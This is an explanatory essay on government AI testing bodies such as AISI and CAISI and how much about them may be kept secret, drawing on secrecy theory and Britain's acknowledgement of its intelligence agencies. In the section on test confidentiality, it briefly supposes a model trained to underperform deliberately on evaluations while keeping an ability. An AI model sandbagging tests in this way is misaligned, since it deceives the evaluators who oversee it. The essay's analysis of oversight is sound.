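# Public acknowledgement and secrecy of government bodies that test AI systems

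## What government AI evaluators do, and what about them can be kept secret

Government AI evaluators test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISSI by November 2026. Both often examine a model before its developer releases it to the public. Some of the material they handle would be harmful in the wrong hands, so few people expect them to publish all of it. It is less clear how much a government may reasonably keep secret, and the answer may differ for the test questions, the rules of testing, the results and the body itself.

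Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the three together because each is a technical institution inside government, has a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and lacks regulatory powers, so it cannot fine a developer or forbid a launch. The institutes do research, help to develop standards and link governments with companies, and testing is central to all of this work. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, the American one had $10 million for 2024/2025, and Japan's funding was unclear. The European Union's AI Office dates from the same period and also evaluates models, but unlike the three institutes it regulates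 the whole European AI market.

By November 2024 there were enough such bodies to form an international network. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. Governments launched these institutes publicly, several of them around summits. Outsiders cannot know whether some state also runs one that it has never announced.

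### How evaluators get hold of unreleased models

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an evaluator can test an unreleased one only if the developer gives it access, which developers mostly do by voluntary agreement. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). It reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, so every major American developer now takes part, as Tom's Hardware noted.

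Companies that give evaluators access voluntarily can also withhold it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Without regulatory powers, AISI has no obvious way to insist on access. Participation described as voluntary can also come with government requirements. A White House official called the companies' participation voluntary in August 2026, but according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration had by then begun to require its own approval for the lists of partners who could use certain Anthropic and OpenAI models.

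Because evaluators depend on developers' goodwill, they have a motive for discretion that is unrelated to security. An evaluator that embarrassed a developer by publishing results without warning might not get access to the next model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how evaluators need to cooperate closely with the leading companies to get any access, but this closeness creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to watch. Outsiders can judge whether that has happened only if they can see something of how the body works.

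### One evaluation, from access to report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the process, much of which takes place before the evaluators receive the model. They first draw up a risk model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could enable an attack on critical infrastructure. They then develop tasks based on the risk model and, ideally, set a threshold, the score or ability at which a model should be treated differently. They also write down the methods, the scoring and a draft of the report in advance, because the launch may be close and leave little time for checks.

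The developer then provides access, preferably to two versions of the model: the finished one that the public will get, and a "helpful only" one that does not refuse requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why evaluators need both. Testing the version without safeguards indicates how much harm is possible if someone steals the model or gets around its refusals, while testing the finished version shows whether the refusals work. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses harmful requests may be safe to offer through the company's own servers but not to release as a file that anyone can download and alter. Bowen and colleagues found that government and other outside evaluators mostly saw only the finished version. That has since changed, at least in the United States, where NIST says developers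 now frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Testing starts with automated evaluations, the least laborious method. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines these as evaluations that use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgement. Often another language model does the marking. AISI allows one to two weeks for this stage, including checks and reporting. If the scores suggest a worrying jump in capability, one to two weeks of manual work follow, then perhaps several weeks of red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. At every stage,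 the evaluators also have to try to improve the model's performance with better prompts, extra training or software tools, because a low score may understate what the model can do. They compare the results with those of human experts, novices or earlier models, and write their report.

In one recent report of this kind, published on 1 December 2026, AISI gave results from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network of a fictional research company. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its systems, and their only objective was to take administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra,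 succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI also published the test's weak points. The models ran without safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than intended.

Publication on this scale is unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said in January that public reporting on government-led assessments "remains uncommon and limited". CAISI has since stopped publishing its own assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

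### Six layers of disclosure

It does not help much to ask whether a body of this kind is "secret", because a government can decide separately about six layers of information:

1. Existence and name: that the state runs such a body, and under what name.
2. Mandate and legal basis: its tasks and powers, and the law, order or ministerial decision behind them.
3. Leadership, staff and budget: who runs it, how many people work there and what it costs.
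4. Procedures, criteria and thresholds: how it chooses models, which risks it tests for, what score changes a model's treatment, and what happens then.
5. Test content: the questions, answer keys, simulated networks and attack prompts.
6. Findings: what the tests revealed about a particular model.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, falls into two of these categories. The tasks are test content, while the scoring rule and any limit a government sets on the score belong with the criteria.

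Suppose a country founds a Model Testing Office. The founding law is public, the director appears before parliament, and the state budget lists 40 staff. The office announces that it tests for help with biological weapons, but it doesn't publish the 300 questions it uses or the score at which it would ask a company to delay a launch. It gives the results only to the company and one minister. This office is open about its existence, mandate and leadership, and closed about its test content and findings. It is partly open about its criteria, because outsiders know there is a limit but not what it is. Lawyers call this a shallow secret, since a journalist knows enough to ask about it. With a deep secret, outsiders would not know there was anything to ask about. If instead the law were secret and the director anonymous, but ministers quoted test scores in their speeches, the findings would be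 public without the information listeners need to judge them.

A layer can also be open to some people and closed to others. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 guidance post by Canada's AI safety institute on the industry department's website, distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments' evaluators, and the model's developer. Unlike a member of the public, the developer may need every detail of a weakness to repair it.

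Avowal, or public acknowledgement, is an official statement by a government that a body exists, usually with its name and purpose. It makes the first layer public, and generally some of the second. Even an accurate press leak is not avowal, because the statement has to come from the government. Avowal does not commit the government to disclosing anything about criteria, test content or findings, so it can avow a body in one sentence and never mention it again.

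### Why test content stays confidential

ISED recommends openness by default and lists what evaluators should hold back. One reason for holding material back is contamination. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, so a published test may well end up in the next model's training data. That model's score is then not a useful prediction of how it will handle anything new. A developer can also deliberately train a model on thousands of practice questions generated from the released ones. ISED therefore doubts that holding back a small sample would achieve much. A large part of the test set has to stay private, though evaluators still disagree about how large. Evaluators also seek guarantees that a company will not log the questions they put to its model, for the same reason.

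Contamination is a strong reason for hiding questions and answers. It justifies hiding procedures only when a description is so exact that a developer could rebuild the test from it. It does not justify hiding the list of risks under test, just as announcing that an exam will include algebra does not ruin the exam. Scores do not reveal the questions either, so contamination is mostly not a reason to hide findings. Thresholds are a harder case, because a company that knew one might train a model to score just below it on test day while keeping the ability. AISI does count deliberate underperformance among its concerns for the future. But recognising the questions would help such a company far more than knowing the threshold, and the questions are already secret. Hiding thresholds also has a drawback, because a company that does not know the threshold cannot plan to stay below it.

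Some test material is dangerous in itself. To find out whether a model can help with a chemical weapon, evaluators need questions about chemical weapons and the correct answers. A full record of successful jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, would show people how to misuse it. This danger is a reason to withhold test content, findings that describe how an attack worked, and some of the procedures, since detailed risk models draw on sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. ISED suggests that evaluators who withhold a dataset can instead publish how they built and validated it, a description of its contents, and a few invented sample items.

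Headline findings are more awkward to publish because attackers can read them too. When AISI announced that two models could take over a hardened network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security reported. No version of that warning would have reached only defenders. The case for publishing it rests on there being many more organisations that can act on it than attackers who did not already know.

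Evaluators with early access also learn companies' secrets, including products that are not yet on sale and weaknesses that nobody has fixed, and a model without safeguards would be worth stealing. RUSI (2026), a study by the British defence think tank, drew on expert workshops to map the risks that outside access creates and ways to reduce them. Commercial confidentiality covers findings about a particular model, and sometimes the fact that a test is under way. Much less needs protecting once the model is on sale and the developer has fixed the weakness. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, stresses that the factors behind decisions about what to share fluctuate and need continuous monitoring. Evaluators can sometimes publish without naming the product, as AISI did with an early set of results on four models, which Bowen and colleagues describe as anonymised.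 Criteria that apply to every developer are no single company's secret, so commercial confidentiality is no reason to hide them.

None of these reasons applies to the body's existence, mandate or budget. A government that wanted to conceal those would need different arguments, such as the ones states have made for their intelligence services. This leaves two separate questions. Should a government publicly name a body that tests AI models and disclose its mandate? And how far may secrecy about its methods extend beyond the content of the tests?

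Governments publicly acknowledge the institutes in the international network, but the evaluators have not settled what they should share about their work. AISI, summing up the network's discussions in February 2026, wrote that this "remains an open question". The United States has meanwhile extended secrecy to how models are selected and tested. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a 2026 executive order under which a classified threshold determines which models the government previews before anyone else. The newsletter TMD reported that only the participating companies would learn the details of the accompanying testing framework.

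## The arguments for and against acknowledging a secret state body

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) asked how far outsiders know that officials are hiding something, whereas writers on state secrecy usually ask how much a government hides or whether it should. His distinction between deep and shallow secrets comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who drew it in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. Scheppele thought deep secrets were presumptively unjust because people who do not suspect a secret cannot ask about it or complain.

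Pozen argued that two categories, deep and shallow, are too few for government secrets, because the same secret may be deep for the public and shallow for a parliamentary committee. He proposed using four measures to place each secret on a scale instead.

### Four measures of depth

Pozen's running example is an imaginary CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. The number of people who know that a secret exists matters because each may reveal a clue, and outsiders can put the clues together. The kinds of people who know also matter. CIA officers have similar training and habits of silence, so they may never question the plan, but a few Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, might well try to stop it.

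The depth of a secret also depends on how much people know. During the Second World War Americans expected their government to keep military secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed that these included radiation experiments on human beings. Knowing that secrets existed gave them no useful warning of the experiments. The last measure is how soon people know. If the public learns of a plot to kill the prime minister only the day after it succeeds, nobody can influence it any more, and Pozen would still call it a deep secret.

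The same scale applies to the Model Testing Office, the hypothetical evaluator with 40 staff and 300 secret questions about biological weapons. Its government might deny that the office exists, confirm only its name, or publish its mandate while keeping the tests secret.

| Measure | Existence denied | Bare name | Published mandate, secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people know | About 60 | Anyone who follows the news | Anyone who follows the news |
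| Which kinds of people | Officials of one ministry and a few company employees | Also legislators, judges, journalists and foreign governments | Also legislators, judges, journalists and foreign governments |
| How much outsiders know | Nothing | That the office exists | Its tasks, powers and the risks it tests for, but none of the questions |
| How soon they know | After a leak, if ever | On the day of the announcement, perhaps years after the office opened | Before the office opens, if parliament debates the law first |

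The figure of 60 assumes 40 staff, a minister with four advisers, and five people at each of three AI companies who arrange access to unreleased models. An AI evaluator is hard to hide as completely as the CIA plot because the government has to tell these company employees about it. An office that tested only models already on sale could pose as an ordinary customer, but it would have no access to models before launch.

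Confirming only the office's name tells more people that it exists but little about what it does. Outsiders can guess that it tests models, but they cannot tell which dangers it looks for or whether it can delay a launch. An office whose name is public can also still keep a deep secret. If its staff began using models without safeguards to write cyberweapons, citizens who had heard of a testing office would be no better prepared for that than Americans were for the radiation experiments. A published mandate gives them more protection, because a journalist who hears a rumour about cyberweapons can compare it with what the law permits.

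### Kant's publicity test and Thompson's argument

The scale only describes secrets. To judge them, philosophers usually start with a test Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. In the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), actions that affect other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant took it as a sign that a principle was unjust if officials could not announce it without provoking universal opposition and so defeating their purpose.

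Kant's test requires officials to be able to defend a principle before an ideal, rational public, but they need not publish anything. Kant meant the test only to identify injustice, so passing it does not make a principle just. The test also applies to principles, not individual acts. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the targets would leave beforehand. The raid is still not unjust, and the police can say openly that they keep the dates of raids secret.

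The example also exposes a weakness in the test. The result depends on how generally the principle is worded, so almost any secret fails if the wording is narrow and a great many pass if it is broad. The encyclopedia entry applies the test to official replies that neither confirm nor deny that a document exists. It concludes that a rule allowing such replies can pass if the public can debate the permitted grounds and there are checks against abuse.

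David Luban, a philosopher whom the entry cites, suggested refining the test so that defeat by publicity counts against a principle only if whatever defeats it has some moral justification. Criminals who flee a raid have no such justification, but citizens who object for good reasons do. The refined test gives fairly clear answers for the Model Testing Office. Publishing its 300 questions would ruin them because developers could train on them, but that doesn't suggest that keeping them secret is unjust. If the government hides the whole office because voters would object to it, or because companies would ask what law it acts under, the secrecy fails the test.

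The political theorist Dennis Thompson replaced Kant's imaginary public with a real one. His 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy* starts from a conflict within democracy. Citizens can hold officials to account only for what they know about, yet they also want some policies that work only in secret. His solution was second-order publicity about first-order secrecy, which means that a government may keep a secret if the decision to keep it can be debated in public. American rules for classifying documents work this way. Anyone can read the executive order that contains them and argue that it is too broad, without learning what is in any classified document.

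Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued in 1996 that a government may keep the details of a policy secret, but must disclose the policy itself and the fact that some details are secret (quoted in Sagar, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007). Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. Under this rule, the Model Testing Office may keep its test questions secret, but the government must acknowledge that the office exists.

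Thompson allowed an exception for policies so delicate that even a general announcement would wreck them. He gave no examples, so Pozen supplied two. One was an assassination plot. In the other, health officials say nothing about an unknown virus until they can tell whether it is dangerous, because an early warning might cause panic. Both are single episodes. An AI evaluator that has just found something alarming in an unreleased model may be in much the same position as the health officials, and could reasonably say nothing for some weeks. That hardly justifies hiding the evaluator's existence for years. Pozen lists a crisis and a prompt, full admission afterwards among the factors that make a hidden policy less objectionable, but neither applies to a permanent office that the government never means to acknowledge.

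If citizens voted for a law that let the government run offices it never acknowledges, they would have debated the secrecy in public, so the law would seem to satisfy Thompson. Pozen thinks such a vote would give up self-government rather than delegate it, because afterwards nobody outside a small group could learn what that group was doing. His objection is somewhat weaker if the law also requires officials to tell a committee of legislators about every such office, though the public still has to trust the committee.

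Others think Thompson allowed too much secrecy. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* treats access to official information as a human right and disputes both grounds he gave for secrecy, which were necessity and public debate about the secrecy. A post on the Blog of the APA (2026) also questions necessity as a ground, because even when a government needs a secret, citizens cannot hold officials to account for it and lose their share in making the policy.

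### The case for acknowledgement

Courts and freedom-of-information offices act only when someone brings them a case or a request. Pozen pointed out that people making requests in the United States have to describe the records they want, which nobody can do for an office they have never heard of. Legislators are somewhat better placed because they can require regular reports on a whole area of government, but they cannot foresee everything they ought to ask for. Once they know an office's name, they can ask what it cost last year, and any official who won't answer has to refuse openly. Congress learned the danger of hidden budgets from the finances of the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency.

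Secrecy also deprives the office of help. Pozen observed that outsiders do not know what the secret-keepers are planning, and that the secret-keepers never hear what outsiders could have told them. This matters a good deal in AI testing, where the methods are new and evaluators still disagree about them. A biologist who could explain why a popular kind of test question is misleading will not write to an office she does not know exists.

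Acknowledgement also has practical advantages for recruitment and foreign contacts. An acknowledged office can advertise for machine-learning engineers, who have well-paid alternatives, and its staff can tell their next employer where they worked. It can also join the international network of evaluators and compare methods with AISI. These are conveniences more than necessities, since secret services have long approached recruits privately and dealt with allied services out of public view. A hidden evaluator could do the same, but it would have fewer candidates to choose from and fewer colleagues to learn from.

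A deep secret does not harm trust while it lasts, because people don't know there is anything to resent. But Pozen expects greater outrage when it comes out, since people who had no warning feel duped. He also thinks deep secrets may be more likely to leak, because an unhappy insider has so few people to complain to. His example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who exposed the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program by telephoning *The New York Times*. The existence of a hidden AI evaluator could also leak when company employees who know about it change jobs.

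Pozen calls this part of his argument speculative and concedes that it would be very difficult to test whether deep secrets lead to worse policy. Researchers can study only the deep secrets that were revealed, which may differ from those that stayed hidden. The point about courts and information requests is better supported, because it follows from how those procedures work.

The case for publishing a body's mandate as well as its name is stronger when the mandate gives the body power over others. *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article, argues that secret law threatens democratic accountability and individual liberty but also serves practical security purposes, so some examples are odious and others nearly harmless. A secret rule about which safe holds the Model Testing Office's answer key would be nearly harmless, but one allowing the office to delay a product would be much worse, because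 a company would have to obey a law that its customers and competitors could not read.

### The case against acknowledgement

Officials who oppose acknowledgement often worry less about the first admission than about the questions that follow it. William Colby, a former CIA director, told Congress that if it disclosed a single figure for the intelligence budget, people would at once argue about what the figure included and why it had changed. He thought they would soon be discussing the agencies' activities in detail. Margaret Thatcher's rule against admissions about Britain's secret services rested on a similar fear. A government that has named its AI evaluator can expect to be asked whether it tested last week's new model. If it says yes about most models, refusing to comment on one is itself a clue. It also cannot take back an admission, whereas a government that has said nothing can still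 acknowledge its evaluator later.

The government can reduce this danger by deciding in advance which questions it will not answer. If it never comments on individual models, its silence about one of them reveals nothing. Colby's own example, the intelligence budget, did not end as he wanted. Steven Aftergood (2014), reviewing a book on state secrecy for Lawfare, noted that Congress had since overturned long-standing barriers to disclosing it. Colby may have been right that questions would follow, but legislators decided they could accept them. His objection applies mainly to disclosing details. It applies to acknowledging that a body exists only if the government cannot keep to the limits it sets, and officials do not always know beforehand whether they can.

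A related objection, the mosaic argument, is that facts which are harmless separately may be revealing in combination. American courts have accepted it in national security cases. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes a line from the Supreme Court's decision in *CIA v. Sims*: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. A job advertisement for a virologist reveals little by itself. An analyst who also sees a contract for a secure server room and a record of the director's visits to one AI company shortly before a launch could infer whose model the office is testing and for what. The office's name matters because an analyst who has never heard of it has no reason to connect the three.

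Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, remarked that the theory, which holds that separate facts can reveal more when combined, is uncontroversial as a description of how intelligence analysts work, but governments mostly use it to argue for withholding information. Any fact might combine with some other fact, so the argument sets no natural limit on what can be withheld. Davis, who researches access to official information, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to invite overuse and that more agencies were relying on it. Pozen adds that this kind of secrecy also stops citizens and allies from combining facts in ways that might improve policy.

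The mosaic argument supports hiding the details of an AI evaluator's work much more strongly than hiding its existence. Ten members of the international network already acknowledge such bodies, so a competent foreign analyst will suspect that other technically advanced states have them too, and will look for clues such as a virologist or a server room even without confirmation. Confirming that the body exists would give the analyst some information, but far less than a list of contracts or a testing schedule would.

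Publishing names and addresses carries a more direct risk. An evaluator may hold models without safeguards alongside questions and answers about weapons. A foreign intelligence service that knows where the office is and who works there can try to bribe employees or break into their home computers. This is a good reason to withhold the address and most of the names, and a government can do so while acknowledging the office and its director. Acknowledgement still adds some risk, because once the office has a public name, some of its staff will mention it to friends or put it on a CV, and open recruitment makes them easier to find.

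Another worry is that naming a body may reassure people without good reason. When a minister mentions that the Model Testing Office examines new models, listeners may assume that it finds the dangers and that somebody acts on them. But the office may have too few staff to test properly, or companies may ignore its advice. Knowing only the body's name could therefore leave people with a less accurate picture than silence would, since they might demand a law if they believed that nobody was testing the models. A secret that the public knows about can also hide wrongdoing. Condon, an American law professor, has written about such "shallow secrets" that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct by the government.

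This is a serious objection to publishing only the office's name, but a weak reason for denying that the office exists, because someone who has heard of it can at least ask what powers it has and what happened to its last warning. The remedy is to publish more, starting with the mandate and what the office cannot do. Supporters of open government would go further. Pozen's conclusion that there is a vast space between total exposure and total stealth is "very troubling", according to the National Security Archive's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010).

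### Can outsiders judge whether secrecy is justified?

All these replies assume that someone outside the government can weigh the harm of a disclosure against its benefits, which the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts. He argued in 2007 that nobody can work out in public how much harm a piece of information would do without revealing it. Democracies therefore leave the calculation to the executive, even though it is the branch they suspect of abusing secrecy.

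Sagar also doubts Thompson's rule that officials must defend a secret policy in general terms. Giving reasons for secrecy can itself do damage. His example is the "black secret", whose existence officials will neither confirm nor deny because either answer might compromise it. The executive again decides whether giving reasons would do too much damage, and it can excuse itself from the rule or offer reasons so general that no one can check them.

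In his book *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) argued that the usual answer to the problem he had raised, letting lawmakers and judges see what the public cannot, is inadequate because they lack both the relevant information and the ability to determine what harm disclosure would cause. In a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, he added that if the government briefs only a few legislators, the public has to trust people whose "own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view". Eric Posner, reviewing the book in *The New Republic*, wrote that Sagar even approves of judges deferring to the executive on secrecy, because judges have repeatedly said they lack the training to second-guess soldiers and spies. In his 2007 article, Sagar had concluded that democracies in practice depend on leaks to expose abuse, and therefore on the character of leakers and of the private institutions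 that publish the leaks.

Aftergood thought this too pessimistic about legislators. Besides opening up the intelligence budget, Congress had forced faster declassification of millions of pages, often over the objections of the agencies' own classifiers. Congress knew that the budget and the documents existed, so these examples do not refute Sagar, but they suggest that his doubt is weaker for shallow secrets than for deep ones, which is a reason for acknowledgement. Outsiders who cannot check the executive's claims about harm also have no particular reason to believe them.

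Outsiders can judge some claims about the need for secrecy around an AI evaluator much better than others. If a government said that merely naming its evaluator would endanger the country, anyone could point to the governments that have named theirs and ask why this one is different. Outsiders couldn't judge the same claim about publishing a threshold unless they knew what the threshold was and what an attacker or a developer could do with it.

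## Britain's acknowledgement of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, 1989 to 1994

For most of the twentieth century, British governments held that even discussing their intelligence agencies in public would damage the country. MI5, officially the Security Service, works against spies and terrorists, mainly inside Britain. MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service or SIS, gathers intelligence abroad. GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, intercepts foreign communications and protects Britain's own. Until 1989, no Act of Parliament set out what any of them was for.

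Both main parties kept silent about the intelligence agencies. In 1963, after the former MI6 officer Kim Philby defected to the Soviet Union, the Conservative prime minister Harold Macmillan told MPs that it was dangerous to discuss such matters, and the Labour leader Harold Wilson agreed. *Party politics and intelligence* (Lomas, 2021) describes how backbenchers sometimes broke the taboo, usually after a spy scandal, but learned very little. Wilson later wrote that a prime minister's answers on the subject were "uniformly uninformative".

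### When ministers acknowledged each agency

Published accounts give conflicting dates for the acknowledgement. According to *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a report on British surveillance, the government did not acknowledge the agencies until the Intelligence Services Act 1994. History News Network's *Lady Thatcher opposed official recognition of MI6* also gives 1994 for both MI5 and MI6. The BBC's *National Archives* traces the first acknowledgement of MI5 to a scandal in the late 1980s. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, contains earlier statements.

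The government had acknowledged MI5 by 1963 at the latest, when an official report by the judge Lord Denning printed the 1952 directive in which a home secretary had set out the service's purpose. Douglas Hurd, home secretary in 1988, told MPs that the directive still applied, according to Hansard (1988). The UK Parliament's *Security Service Act 1989*, whose first section begins "There shall continue to be a Security Service", therefore gave a legal basis to an agency the government had already acknowledged.

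The journalist Duncan Campbell had revealed GCHQ's purpose in 1976, but no minister confirmed it until 12 May 1983, when Margaret Thatcher told MPs in a statement that GCHQ provided signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals (Hansard, 1983). When an MP asked about this the following January, she replied that no member of the government had publicly referred to that function before her statement (Hansard, 1984).

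Prime Minister John Major acknowledged MI6's "continuing existence" on 6 May 1992. He probably chose "continuing" because the government had already published an official history of wartime intelligence. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 then gave MI6 and GCHQ the legal basis that MI5 already had.

| Agency | Official acknowledgement | First Act of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 | By 1963, in Lord Denning's report | Security Service Act 1989 |
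| GCHQ | 12 May 1983, for its intelligence work | Intelligence Services Act 1994 |
| MI6 | 6 May 1992 | Intelligence Services Act 1994 |

### Thatcher's rule, and why it gave way

Thatcher had opposed the wartime history too. In July 1978, as Leader of the Opposition, she wrote to the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, that two judges who once taught her law had given her a rule: "never admit to anything unless you have to". In the version of the letter that History News Network quotes, she also wrote that any admission should have specific reasons and stay within defined limits. The International Spy Museum's *'Never admit anything unless you have to'*, by the historian Christopher Moran, reports that when she heard the CIA had endorsed the history, she replied that she had little confidence in its judgement about publication. Moran interprets this as criticism of the CIA's failure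 to keep its "dirty tricks" hidden in the 1970s.

In 1981 the Security Commission, which investigated breaches of security, recommended publicly acknowledging the agencies because MI6's existence was already common knowledge. A working party of officials under Sir Antony Duff, who coordinated intelligence in Whitehall, rejected the idea. Lomas reports that the group feared acknowledgement would prompt more questions about budgets, control and oversight.

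The government publicly acknowledged GCHQ's work two years later because of Geoffrey Prime, who had passed GCHQ's secrets to the Soviet Union. Thatcher described what GCHQ did when she announced the findings of an inquiry into his case. In January 1984 the government banned trade unions at GCHQ. Thatcher, in *House of Commons PQs*, used the acknowledgement to defend the ban, arguing that it brought GCHQ into line with the other intelligence agencies now that the government had acknowledged it as one. She also cited the loss of some 10,000 working days to strikes in 1979 and 1981.

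The strongest pressure to acknowledge MI5 came from European human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with people's private lives only if the interference has a basis in law. In 1985 Cathy Massiter, a former MI5 officer, alleged that the service had monitored left-wing groups, including the National Council for Civil Liberties. Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, two former officials of the council, took a case to the European Court of Human Rights, claiming that MI5's files on them invaded their privacy. Lomas found that the government expected the court to rule MI5's activities illegal because no statute covered them.

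MI5 also had reasons for wanting a law. Peter Wright, a retired officer, had written a memoir, *Spycatcher*, and the government's attempts to suppress it made it a bestseller. Sir Robert Armstrong, the cabinet secretary, had to testify in a Sydney court, where he drew ridicule for refusing to acknowledge that MI6 existed. On 30 March 1988 Hurd wrote to Thatcher that the publicity was making people less willing to help MI5, and that its director general feared allies would share fewer secrets. The director general supported legislation. Thatcher replied, "If it can be limited," according to the files that the BBC read.

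These letters are better evidence than a minister's speech, because Hurd was writing in secret to a prime minister who disliked the idea. They show an agency complaining that its lack of public standing was harming its operations, the reverse of the usual argument for silence. Duff had changed his mind as well. By 1985 he was head of MI5, and according to Lomas, a meeting with him persuaded Hurd that a law was necessary. Thatcher had still not abandoned her rule, but she had accepted an admission for a specific reason and asked for limits.

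### Major's statement of 6 May 1992

Party politics had more to do with the acknowledgement of MI6. Sir Patrick Wright, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote in his diary in December 1991 that civil servants needed to draw up terms for acknowledgement and oversight before the general election, because Labour's manifesto would call for oversight. The Conservatives won, but in May 1992 *The Times* reported, citing sources in Washington, that the government was about to acknowledge MI6. Ministers hastily amended the speech in which the Queen would announce their programme, and Major apologised to his cabinet for not telling them sooner.

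Major (1992), in *Mr Major's Commons Statement on the Loyal Address*, told MPs that MI6 was separate from MI5 and supplied foreign intelligence to support the government's foreign, defence, security and economic policies. Its chief, Sir Colin McColl, was appointed by the foreign secretary and could see the prime minister on demand. Major promised a law, but he distinguished between acknowledging that MI6 existed and commenting on its operations, which the government would continue to refuse to do. He argued that even what a minister left unsaid could reveal something that affected the safety of staff.

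The statement did not change what former employees could say. Statewatch's *MI6* (1992) reported that MI6's welfare officer wrote to tell them that avowal "does not mean that we can reveal anything about our previous association". They still could not describe how the service was organised or name old colleagues, and MI6 numbered the letters to keep track of them.

Some MPs wanted much more openness. In a motion titled *Secret Intelligence Services* (Flynn, 1992), dozens of them welcomed "minute progress to glasnost" and complained that they could not even ask where the agencies' London operations were. A week later, Flynn asked whether Parliament would scrutinise MI5 and MI6. Major offered no new committee, replying that ministers already oversaw the services closely and that Parliament could debate the matter when the legislation arrived (Hansard, 1992).

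### What the 1994 Act disclosed

The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* came fully into force on 15 December 1994. It gave MI6 the job of obtaining information about people outside the British Islands and of performing "other tasks" relating to them. Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that these tasks could include frustrating terrorists, disrupting networks that spread weapons, and influencing events abroad in Britain's favour (Hansard, 1993). GCHQ could monitor or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and obtain information from encrypted material. Both agencies could act only in the interests of national security or the country's economic well-being, or to prevent or detect serious crime.

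The Act also required the head of each agency to keep it politically neutral and to report to ministers. A minister could sign a warrant that made it lawful to enter or interfere with property, and could authorise certain acts abroad. A commissioner, who was a serving or retired senior judge, reviewed how ministers used these powers, and a tribunal heard complaints from the public. Parliament had already created a commissioner and a tribunal for MI5 in 1989.

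The 1994 Act also set up a committee of parliamentarians, which the 1989 Act had not done. The Intelligence and Security Committee had nine members from both Houses, three more than the Bill had first proposed, and examined the expenditure, administration and policy of all three agencies. Hurd had argued against such a committee in 1988. He told MPs then that if its members saw secrets, they could report only in monosyllables, and if they did not, they would have little of interest to report. He also claimed that nobody could separate policy from operations in practice.

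In 1994 Hurd, now foreign secretary, asked MPs to approve a committee that depended on that same separation. Labour's Jack Cunningham read Hurd's old speech back to him. Hurd replied that the arguments were the same but that the government had found a way to reconcile them, according to Hansard's *Intelligence Services Bill*. Mackay explained more concretely in the Lords that a committee overseeing only MI5 would have run into problems in 1989, because MI5 worked closely with MI6, which the government had not yet avowed. Acknowledging MI6 removed that obstacle to oversight.

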